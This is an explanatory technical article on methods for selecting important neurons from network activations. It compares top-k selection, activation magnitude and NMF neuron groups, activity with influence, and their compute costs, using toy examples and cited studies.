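# Selecting important neurons from activations: five families of methods, what each computes and what each costs

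## What it means for a neuron to be important, and how cost is counted

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. The output of that function is the neuron's activation. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations differ from one input to the next. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces every activation.

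Neuron selection means picking out the units that matter for a given input or kind of input. An engineer may want to know why a network labelled a photograph "dog", or to be warned when an input looks unlike anything in the training data. In both cases the activations hold useful information, but there are far too many to read and often too many to store.

Image networks can produce too many activations to store. Most of their layers are convolutional, meaning that a small filter slides across the image and computes one activation at every position, so it picks up the same pattern wherever it occurs. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. For a batch of N images, a layer's activations form an array of size N × h × w × c, where h and w are the grid's height and width and c is the number of channels. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*,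 Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and, to stay within memory, kept only the c activations at one random position per photograph.

VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has thirteen convolutional layers. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels they produce about 13.5 million activations:

| Convolutional layers | Grid | Channels per layer | Activations per layer | Subtotal |
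|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 3,211,264 | 6,422,528 |
| 3 and 4 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 1,605,632 | 3,211,264 |
| 5 to 7 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 2,408,448 |
| 8 to 10 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 1,204,224 |
| 11 to 13 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 301,056 |
| All thirteen | | | | 13,547,520 |

Nearly half of the total comes from the first two layers. Using a 32 by 32 pixel image reduces the total to 276,480 activations. Many methods for image networks also reduce the count by treating a whole channel as one neuron and summarizing its grid as a single number, such as the maximum. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, which is a manageable number to rank. In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the network's MLP layers (plain layers without filters), and each neuron has a separate activation for every token, which is a word or word fragment.

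### Three questions and five families

People who ask which neurons matter may want to know which neurons have the largest activations, which neurons change the output, or which past inputs produced similar activations. Measuring activity or effect on the output gives every neuron a number, so the neurons can be ranked directly. Searching for similar past inputs gives a list of inputs, such as the twenty training photographs whose activations are closest to those of a new photograph. Identifying neurons from that list takes a further step, such as checking which activations the twenty photographs have in common.

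*DeepStreamCE* (Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah, 2020) groups the existing methods into five families. The researchers wanted a method fast enough for a continuous flow of images and thought several of the existing ones required too much computation. Top-k selection keeps the k most active neurons, or the top k percent, in each layer. Activation magnitude methods use the size of all the activations in a layer at once. The third family, average activations with clustering, computes each neuron's mean activation over a class of inputs, such as all the dogs. These three families start from activity. Nearest-neighbour methods look for similar past inputs. Only backpropagation methods, which work backwards from the output, aim to measure influence.

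### Activity and influence

A neuron's influence is how much the network's output would change if we changed or removed the neuron's activation. This can differ from how active the neuron is. Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 10, 6, 3 and 1, and the output score is their sum weighted by 0.1, −1, 2 and 0. Each neuron contributes its activation times its weight, so the score is 1 − 6 + 6 + 0 = 1. The first neuron is the most active, but removing it would change the score by only 1, while removing the second or third would change it by 6.

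| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Score without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | −6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are the most active, but neurons 2 and 3 are the most influential, since removing either one changes the score by 6. Neuron 1 has the highest activation but barely affects the score because its weight in the output is so small.

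This ranking ignores the sign of the contribution. Someone who wants only the neurons that raise the score would put neuron 3 first and neuron 2 last. Neurons that are influential individually can have no joint influence. Removing neurons 2 and 3 together leaves the score at 1 because their contributions cancel, whereas removing the two most active neurons moves it from 1 to 6. A test that deletes a whole set at once can therefore favour a method that picks individually less influential neurons. The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Setting neuron 2 to zero moves the score by 6, but setting it to its usual activation, if that is 5, moves the score by only 1.

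In the toy layer, a neuron's contribution exactly equals the effect of removing it, because the score is a weighted sum. This need not hold in deep networks, which are nonlinear. If a ReLU follows the score, so that the network outputs zero whenever the score is negative, removing neuron 3 changes the output from 1 to 0, although the neuron's contribution is still 6. An estimate of what a neuron contributes to a chosen output is called an attribution score. The toy layer resembles part of a real language model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as adding its activation times a fixed vector to the running total that later layers read. The toy weights represent how much that vector changes the chosen output, ignoring what later layers do to it.

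In real networks too, a neuron's activity can differ from its influence, though the gap is smaller than the toy layer might suggest. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that class-specific ones, such as "cat neurons", were not especially important, since performance changed little without them. Methods based on class-by-class activity tend to pick neurons of this type.

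On the other side, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in a language model exert most of their influence when they are strongly active. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This supports methods that keep the strongest activations, but the number kept is still large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same kind of test on 23 open models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about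 14,000 to about 286,000. Keeping the strongest fifth of a network's activations may preserve nearly all of its behaviour, but neither experiment tested whether the ten strongest activations are the ten that matter most.

Selecting important neurons assumes that a single neuron is a sensible unit to select, which many researchers doubted for some years. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Evidence from late 2026 points the other way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive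 and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on the threshold for "one thing". In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to replace neurons as the unit of analysis. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so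 opaque after all*, he worried that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. On balance, the new work makes single neurons a reasonable unit to select, at least in recent language models. It gives less support to selecting only a few neurons, since Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

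### Counting the cost

The natural unit of cost is the forward pass, which the network has to make anyway to produce its answer. A selection method may add more forward passes, backward passes (which run from the output towards the input), or arithmetic outside the network, such as sorting, clustering or measuring distances. It may also need stored data, from one average per neuron to the activations of an entire training set. Top-k selection can handle a single photograph, but a nearest-neighbour search needs a collection of other inputs to search. Work done once, before the system goes into use, belongs to the offline phase, and work repeated for every new input belongs to the online phase. A long computation can be acceptable offline but impractical if it has to be repeated for every input.

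The computation needed to measure a neuron's influence depends heavily on the method. The direct method is ablation, which removes each neuron in turn, reruns the network, and compares the outputs. This takes one forward pass for the intact network and one for each neuron, so the toy layer needs five. Ablating the 4,224 channels of VGG16 takes 4,225 passes, and ablating its individual activations takes more than 13.5 million.

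A single backward pass replaces nearly all of those runs. It computes the gradient, which lists the slope for each activation, meaning how fast the output changes as that activation changes slightly. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule one operation at a time. In the toy layer the slopes are the weights, 0.1, −1, 2 and 0, and multiplying them by the activations gives all four contributions. If a neuron in the previous layer raises neuron 1 by 1 and neuron 3 by 0.5 for every unit of its own activation, its slope is 0.1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1. Finding this slope doesn't require rerunning the network, because the backward pass has already computed the slopes of neurons 1 and 3. Every earlier layer reuses the slopes of the layer after it in the same way.

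The saving has a proof behind it. Estimating n slopes by nudging one number at a time takes n + 1 evaluations and, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, carries an unavoidable error, since small nudges increase rounding error and large ones make the approximation worse. The backward method is exact up to ordinary rounding, and its cost is a fixed multiple of one evaluation however large n is. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen put a number on the multiple in 1983. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), their theorem reads

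$$S(\nabla f) \le 5 \cdot S(f),$$

where $f$ is any polynomial, $\nabla f$ is its gradient, and $S$ is the size of the smallest arithmetic circuit that computes the function in question.

A factor of five might come from the work needed for a single multiplication. The forward run does one operation. The backward run then does two for each of the two inputs, a multiplication by the local slope and an addition to that input's running total, which makes five in all.

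ReLU networks are not polynomials, and ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, so the theorem does not directly cover them. Standard software uses a stand-in value for the slope at that point. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, proved that for slopes computed this way, the multiple is still independent of the number of inputs for practically all the functions that machine learning uses. In practice the multiple is lower than five, and Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, put it at two to three in typical cases. This matches the arithmetic in an ordinary layer. The forward pass multiplies by the weights once, the backward pass multiplies by them again, and training needs a third round of similar size to get slopes for the weights. Selecting neurons needs only the slopes for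 the activations, so a forward and a backward pass together should take roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

The bound applies to only one output score at a time, so computing a separate set of slopes for each of a thousand classes can take a thousand backward passes. It also covers only arithmetic, not the memory needed to keep intermediate values from the forward pass for the backward pass. At four bytes each, VGG16's convolutional activations take up about 54 megabytes per image.

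### What a stream requires

In streaming use, inputs arrive one after another, and the system must process each before the next arrives and cannot store all the past ones. Chambers and colleagues had in mind safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, where wrong classifications must be caught as quickly as possible. In the strictest version they describe, the system processes each input once and then discards it. A looser version keeps a window of recent inputs.

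Whether a method is fast enough therefore also depends on how often inputs arrive. Suppose a network's forward pass takes 10 milliseconds on a machine that does one run at a time. If an image arrives every 100 milliseconds, the machine has time for ten forward passes per image. A backward pass fits easily, but ablating all 4,224 channels of VGG16 one by one would take over 42 seconds. If an image arrives every 15 milliseconds, even one backward pass doesn't fit, and only methods that add almost no time to the forward pass are fast enough.

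The amount of data the system stores must also not grow with the length of the stream. A table of average activations for each class and channel meets this condition because its size is fixed before the first input arrives. A fixed set of training examples also meets it, provided the system can search the set in the time available. An archive of raw activations would keep growing, by about 47 terabytes a day for VGG16's convolutional layers alone at ten images a second.

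## Top-k selection: Summit counts the most active channels

The selector that takes the least compute ranks the activations that a forward pass has already produced and keeps the largest k. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) used it in *SUMMIT* to describe whole classes of images. Summit is an interactive browser tool for exploring which features an image classifier has learned to detect in, say, a white wolf. They ran it on InceptionV1, whose nine main layers have names such as mixed3a and mixed5b, and on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In Summit, a neuron is a channel.

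### From one image to a count for the class

Summit handles each layer separately. For image $i$ and channel $j$ it takes the largest activation anywhere in the channel's grid:

$$z_{ij} = \max_{x,y}\, a_{ij}(x,y).$$

Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the mean because a mean can hide a small but strong signal. A dog's ear in one corner of a photograph gives an ear channel a high maximum but a low mean, because the rest of the grid is near zero. The maximum's weakness is that a high activation at one stray position counts as much as a pattern that fills the picture.

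Summit then ranks each image's channels by $z_{ij}$ and, for each class, counts the images in which each channel is among the top ones. The counts form a table $A$ with one row per class and one column per channel. If channel 12 is among the top channels for 900 of 1,300 photographs of a fish, the entry for that class and channel is 900. The table doesn't record how active the channel was. InceptionV1 has a few thousand channels in its main layers, so the tables for all 1,000 classes hold only a few million counts, however many images are used.

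Comparing rows shows which classes the network represents similarly. Horsecarts resemble harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, bison and oxen in the middle layers, and machines again in the last layers.

### A fixed count or a share of the total

Hohman and colleagues defined two rules for how many channels to mark. The fixed-count rule marks the $k$ channels with the largest maxima, so the entry for class $c$ and channel $j$ is

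$$A_{cj} = \sum_{i \in c} \mathbf{1}\left[\, z_{ij} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of row } i \,\right].$$

This rule marks $k$ channels whatever the image looks like. If a single channel dominates, the rule still adds $k-1$ weak ones, and if fifty channels are about equally active, it may drop most of them. The cumulative-share rule lets the number vary. It divides each maximum by the total over the layer's $n$ channels, sorts these shares from largest to smallest, and marks the first $m_i$:

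$$p_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{j'=1}^{n} z_{ij'}}, \qquad m_i = \max\Big\{ m : \sum_{r=1}^{m} p_{i(r)} \le 0.03 \Big\},$$

where $p_{i(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest share for image $i$. They used this rule for the activations because the maxima often followed a power law, with a few very large values and a long tail of small ones.

The 3% is a share of the layer's total activation, although Hohman and colleagues also write of recording the top 3% of channels. The two are the same only when all channels are equally active, in which case the rule marks 15 channels in a layer of 500. Real layers are uneven, so it marks fewer. For example, if the three strongest channels hold 1.4%, 1.0% and 0.8% of the total, the formula marks only the first two, because adding the third takes the running total past 3%.

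Following the verbal description that accompanies the formula would mark three channels. The formula requires the running total to stay at or below 3%, but in the description Summit keeps recording channels until the total exceeds 3%, so it includes the channel that crosses the threshold. The description therefore always gives one more channel than the formula.

In the toy layer, the activations 10, 6, 3 and 1 give shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The fixed-count rule with $k=2$ marks neurons 1 and 2 and misses neuron 3, one of the two most influential. At a threshold of 3%, the formula marks no neurons because neuron 1 alone exceeds the limit, while the rule as described marks neuron 1. A threshold of 60% suits such a small layer better. The table applies this threshold to the toy layer (image A) and to two invented images, one with a dominant neuron and one with four similar ones.

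| Image | Activations of neurons 1 to 4 | Fixed count, k = 2 | 60% share, formula | 60% share, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| B | 16, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2 | none | 1 |
| C | 6, 5.5, 4.5, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Marks per neuron | | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

The fixed-count rule gives neurons 1 and 2 the same score, although neuron 2 was barely active in image B. The formula leaves image B out of the counts, and in a real layer it would also leave out any image whose strongest channel holds more than 3% of the total. Hohman and colleagues saw little difference between settings once they had many images, so the extra channel probably matters less for a class of a thousand photographs than for a single photograph.

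### Links between layers

A list of top channels for each layer doesn't show how the channels relate, so Summit also links neighbouring layers. A convolutional layer computes its channel $j$ by filtering every channel $i$ of the previous layer and adding up the results:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}.$$

Each term $X_i * K_i^{(j)}$ is a grid of channel $i$'s contributions to channel $j$. Summit takes the largest value in the grid as the influence of $i$ on $j$, keeps the five most influential channels for each $j$, and counts how often each link is in the top five across the images of a class. Hohman and colleagues kept a fixed number of channels here because the influence values followed a power law less often than the activations did.

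Unlike the channel ranking, this score measures contribution, but only to the next layer. It also favours positive contributions because it takes the largest value, so in the toy layer Summit would rank neuron 3 first and neuron 2 last.

Summit then builds a graph whose nodes are the channels of all nine layers and whose edges are the links, weighted by their counts. It scores the nodes with Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm follows a random walk along the edges and occasionally restarts at a node drawn in proportion to a starting weight. In Summit, this weight is the channel's activation count divided by the largest count in its layer. Nodes that the walk visits often score highly. After 100 iterations, Summit applies the cumulative-share rule again, to the PageRank scores, with a threshold of 7.5% in each layer. The selected channels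 and their links form the class's attribution graph.

The activation counts need only one forward pass per image. The influence step takes more computation because Summit needs the maximum of each term, which an ordinary forward pass immediately adds to the others. There is one term for each pair of channels, so two layers of 500 channels have 250,000. PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class. Hohman and colleagues processed all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a machine with eight GPUs and 80 processor cores, and a single class takes a few minutes on one GPU. All of this can be done offline.

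In its early layers, Summit's graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, contains detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because of its venomous spines, contains no people detectors. From this, Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network uses people to recognise tench.

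The evidence shows that hand channels are active on tench photographs, but not that the network uses them to classify tench. Hands in a photograph will activate these channels whether or not the network needs them for its answer, and the graph stops at mixed5b, so it doesn't connect any channel to the tench score. Removing the hand channels and measuring accuracy on tench would directly test whether the network relies on them.

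### Channels that are active for every image

Hohman and colleagues found five channels, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, that were strongly active whatever the image showed. Channel 67 of mixed3a, for example, responds to the frame of the picture. They confirmed the pattern by eye in more than 100 classes and by computer in all of them, then regenerated every attribution graph without the five channels. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2020) published the code in *summit notebooks*, including an analysis of which channels are used most across all classes.

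This failure comes from ranking raw activations. Neurons differ in their usual level, so a neuron that always sits at 10 outranks one that jumps from 0 to 6 when a fish appears. Counting over a class makes this worse, because the always-active neuron is counted for every image and gets the highest possible count. Comparing classes reveals the problem, but that requires data from many classes, and a single image isn't enough to tell the two neurons apart. Hohman and colleagues also judged the five channels irrelevant based on what activates them, which leaves open whether the network's output depends on them.

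### Top neurons per layer and per token

In language models, researchers usually take the top k neurons per token, per layer, or both. They rank different quantities, and the names can be misleading. In most current models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. It passes one through a smooth function to get a gate, then multiplies the gate by the other sum, called the up-projection, to get the activation.

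*SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running language models on small devices, ranks each neuron by the sum of its absolute activations over all the tokens in a dataset.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) also uses raw activity, under another name. Its purpose is to choose training text for a model that has to do well on particular tasks. For each document it keeps the 20 neurons with the highest "impact" in each layer, out of 6,144 in the model Qwen3-1.7B, and it prefers documents whose lists overlap most with those of example questions. The impact of neuron $k$ is the change in its own layer's output when the neuron is removed:

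$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \lVert h^\top W - h^\top W_{\setminus k} \rVert_2 = |h^\top W_{:,k}|,$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ its weights, and $W_{\setminus k}$ the same weights with column $k$ set to zero. Removing the neuron changes only its own entry, so the impact is simply the absolute size of the neuron's weighted sum. By default the method uses the up-projection, which leaves out the gate. A neuron with a large up-projection and a closed gate adds nothing to the model's computation, yet it can still make the list.

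Raw ranking still did well. Switching off the 20 selected neurons in each layer cut the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 60.6% to 37.1%, while switching off 20 random ones left it at 60.4%. Random neurons are an easy comparison, since most neurons are nearly inactive on any given input. A more informative second test ranked the neurons in each layer by impact and switched them off in groups of 50 with neighbouring ranks. The correlation between a group's impact and the resulting change in loss was 0.71.

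Always-active neurons appear here too. Switching off fewer than 30 neurons in the whole model lowered accuracy by 0.3 points when they were the ones with the highest average impact, close to the 0.1 points for random neurons. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points when they were the ones whose impact differed most between questions from one benchmark, HellaSwag, and random text. These neurons were not specific to HellaSwag, since switching them off lowered accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 36.3% to 2.0%.

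The method needs one forward pass per document. Processing 150 billion tokens took 192 GPU-hours, or about 217,000 tokens per second on each GPU. New models trained on the selected fifth of the text averaged 49.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for models trained on a random fifth.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, rank a contribution score instead. For each token $y$ that the model generates, they multiply a neuron's gate $g_i$ by the weight $w_{i \to y}$ with which the neuron's output feeds directly into that token's score:

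$$f_i(y) = g_i \cdot w_{i \to y}.$$

This resembles the toy layer's contributions, and like them it ignores the effects of later layers. As written, though, the formula leaves out the up-projection, which can be negative, so a neuron that lowers the token's score can be listed as one that raises it.

For each token, Chen and colleagues pool the 64 highest scores from each layer and use the 500th highest as the threshold. This gives the same threshold as ranking every neuron in the model unless one layer holds more than 64 of the true top 500. They chose 64 to save computation, since a 36-layer model then has only 2,304 candidates to rank. They use the resulting sets to choose among 64 attempts at the same question, favouring the one whose neurons overlap most with those of the others.

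For Qwen3-4B-Think, this raised average accuracy across five sets of problems to 79.9%, from 76.7% when picking an attempt at random. But with another model, accuracy on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 92.1% to 89.6%. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-scoring neurons in each answer's set. Keeping 2,000 separated right answers from wrong ones less well than keeping 200,000, and keeping all of them worked best, so the lower-ranked neurons held useful information.

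*H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with hallucination, argues against using raw activity because a highly active neuron can have small output weights, as neuron 1 does in the toy layer. It instead measures the size of the vector each neuron adds, relative to the size of the whole hidden state.

That correction may not be enough. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared scoring methods by taking each method's top five neurons per layer, grouping them into communities, and measuring what share of 852,263 prompts the communities covered. Activation magnitude reached 2.72%, and weighting it by the size of the neuron's output vector reached 2.74%. Multiplying activation by the gradient, which requires a backward pass, reached 9.94%. The size of a neuron's output seems to matter much less than whether it pushes towards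 the model's prediction.

Standardising the activations, which corrects for neurons having different usual levels, gave only 2.53%. This may be because the experiment already controlled for the worst cases, the "always on" neurons. A fixed set of these stayed active both when a community was tested and when one was removed, so they couldn't account for the difference.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the cumulative-share rule to language models. They keep the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. They therefore keep the activation that brings the sum up to that fraction, whereas Summit's rule is ambiguous about whether to keep it.

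They then looked for the largest share of activations they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that drafts a whole text and refines it in steps, they could remove about 83% on the benchmark PIQA but only 51% on WinoGrande. The model therefore needed between 17% and 49% of its activations, far more than the 0.3% of neurons in a neuron-activated graph. The few neurons in such a graph can identify an input, but they are not enough to run the network.

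The number needed also varies by layer, and a fixed count per layer can't adjust for that. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcoders, which are separate models trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers with a small number of active units. They score each unit by its activation times the size of everything it writes to its own and later layers. One version kept 10 units in each of 36 layers for every token, and the other kept the 360 highest-scoring units across all layers. The second version gave 12 to 14 units to most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one on average to the last layer. It reduced the unexplained share of the variance only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%.

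### When the sorting becomes a cost

Ranking a few hundred channels takes almost no time next to a forward pass. Even ranking every activation of an image network is fast. Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues (2026) report in *Prof-K* that PyTorch's standard routine picked the largest 8,192 of 16.8 million values in 0.45 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. VGG16 has slightly fewer values to rank, with 13.5 million convolutional activations for one image.

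Ranking takes noticeable time when a method pools activations from many inputs. At each training step, BatchTopK sparse autoencoders rank the activations of every unit across a whole batch of tokens. In experiments by Dziarmaga and colleagues, this meant ranking 270 million to 2.1 billion values, which took 18.5% to 25.1% of the time for each step with the standard routine.

The Prof-K algorithm shortens the list before ranking it. It draws a random sample, uses one of the sample's higher values as a threshold, then goes through the full list once and ranks only the values that reach the threshold. For example, to find the top 1,000 of a million values, Prof-K could draw a random sample of 10,000. The sample should contain about 10 of the top 1,000, so its 23rd largest value is very likely to be lower than all of them. With that value as the threshold, about 2,300 values should pass, and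 ranking those exactly gives the answer. If too few or too many pass, Prof-K draws a new sample, so the result is always exact.

Prof-K took 1.7 milliseconds on about a billion values, compared with 26.6 milliseconds for the standard routine, and it made the training steps 1.20 to 1.30 times faster. It was no faster than the standard routine on the H100 for lists below about 8 million values. For a selector that ranks one image or one token at a time, it would save at most a fraction of a millisecond.

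## Activation magnitude: The Building Blocks of Interpretability

Activation magnitude methods use the sizes of all of a layer's activations to order or group its channels. Top-k selectors, by contrast, discard everything below a cut-off. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) both ordered and grouped channels in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* while designing visual interfaces for InceptionV1, the image classifier that Hohman and colleagues later used for Summit.

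### The cube of activations

For a single image, the activations of a convolutional layer form a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for channels. In the article, a neuron is one cell of this cube, that is, one channel at one position. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer mixed4d in the middle of InceptionV1 has a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 528 channels, for a total of 103,488 cells.

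Olah and colleagues describe what the layer detects at one position by sorting the 528 activations there from largest to smallest and showing each with a picture optimised to excite its channel strongly. For a position on a Labrador's ear, the first pictures look like floppy ears or fur. Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels that respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, and a shared label would hide the difference.

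The sorting takes very little compute. Sorting 528 numbers takes roughly 5,000 comparisons, so all 196 positions take about a million, while one forward pass of InceptionV1 takes about 1.5 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Generating the pictures takes a lot of compute, but each channel needs only one, and an engineer can generate them all offline.

The result is still 196 lists of 528 channels for one layer and one image. Summing over positions gives one number per channel but loses where the channel fired, while summing over channels loses which channels fired. Olah and colleagues noticed that many channels and positions rise and fall together, so they looked for a way to treat each such group as one unit.

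### Neuron groups from a matrix factorisation

They flatten the cube into a matrix $A$ with one row per position and one column per channel, 196 by 528 for mixed4d. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two much smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad \min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - WH \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With six groups, $H$ is 6 by 528, and each row lists how much every channel contributes to one group. $W$ is 196 by 6, and each column is a map of where in the image that group is active. Together they hold 4,344 numbers in place of 103,488.

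The entries of $W$ and $H$ cannot be negative, so groups can only add to each other and never cancel. This constraint suits ReLU activations, which are also never negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but that the resulting groups seem more independent and more meaningful.

Suppose a layer has three channels, for floppy ears, fur and pointed ears, and the image has three positions. The right-hand columns of the table hold $W$ for a factorisation into two groups.

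| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointed ear | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rows of $H$ are (2, 1, 0) for group 1, which looks like a dog, and (0, 1, 2) for group 2, which looks like a cat. Position 1 is three times the dog group, position 2 is twice the cat group, and position 3 is one of each, since (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). The fit is exact here but only approximate in a real layer.

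An algorithm finds such matrices by improving one while holding the other fixed, then swapping. Suppose it starts with a rough guess for $W$, in which position 1 has one unit of group 1, position 2 has one unit of group 2, and position 3 has one unit of each. The best $H$ for this guess has rows (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Without the constraint, group 2 would get a floppy-ear weight of −1.33, so the algorithm sets that weight to zero and refits the others, which gives a squared error of 13. It then holds $H$ fixed and refits $W$. The amounts of group 1 at the three positions become 1.5, 0.06 and 0.53, those of group 2 become 0, 1.39 and 0.69, and the error falls to 0.41. Later rounds bring group 2 closer to the correct 1-to-2 ratio of fur to pointed ear.

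A standard way to do each half-step comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). It multiplies every entry by a ratio:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^\top A}{W^\top W H}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{A H^\top}{W H H^\top},$$

where $\odot$ and the fraction bars work entry by entry. The ratio exceeds one where the current product is too small and is below one where it is too large. Multiplying by a non-negative ratio can't make an entry negative, and Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one update to the next.

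The output is an unranked set of groups, and a channel can belong to more than one, as fur does. The order of the groups carries no information. Their overall size doesn't either, because doubling a row of $H$ and halving the matching column of $W$ leaves the product unchanged. Sorting the weights inside one group ranks its channels by how typical they are of the group, which would put floppy ear ahead of fur in group 1, but this order doesn't measure how much the group matters.

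The factorisation also depends on what $A$ contains. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that factorising activations emphasises what the network detected, factorising gradients emphasises what would change its answer, and factorising attribution scores emphasises what caused the answer it gave. The paper's main example uses activations.

### What the factorisation costs

Olah and colleagues published a notebook for the neuron groups, built on their visualisation library Lucid. The user chooses the number of groups, which is six in mixed4d for the example photograph of a dog and a cat, and five for one of flowers. The code runs one forward pass, factorises the activations, and orders the groups by where they peak from left to right in the image. It then generates an 80-by-80-pixel picture for each group.

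The factorisation uses scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF*, which by default adjusts one entry at a time and stops after at most 200 rounds. Most of the work in each round is multiplying $A$ by $H^\top$ and $A^\top$ by $W$. With six groups, these two products take 2 × 6 × 103,488, or about 1.24 million, multiply-adds, and smaller products bring the total to 1.3 million. Two hundred rounds therefore take about 260 million multiply-adds, roughly a sixth of a forward pass.

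That is little computation for a method that solves a new optimisation problem for every image, but it grows with the number of layers. The nine main layers of InceptionV1 hold about 1.2 million activations, so factorising them all could take around 3 billion multiply-adds, or two forward passes. The running time could be longer than expected from the operation count, because scikit-learn runs on the CPU and each iteration has to wait for the previous one.

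Making the pictures takes far more computation than finding the groups. At 512 optimisation steps each, Lucid's default, six small pictures need 3,072 forward passes and as many backward passes on images with about an eighth of the usual pixels. That is equivalent to several hundred full-sized forward and backward passes. An engineer can't make the pictures in advance because the groups depend on the input image. Selecting neurons doesn't require the pictures.

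### Can one factorisation serve later images?

Olah and colleagues wrote that each image "requires calculating a unique set of groups." $W$ must be recomputed because it is a map of one particular image, but $H$ only describes channels, so in principle one could keep it. Scikit-learn has a function that holds the fitted $H$ fixed and solves only for a new $W$. For mixed4d, this would require one multiplication of $A$ by $H^\top$ and some updates that take little compute, perhaps 2 million multiply-adds in all.

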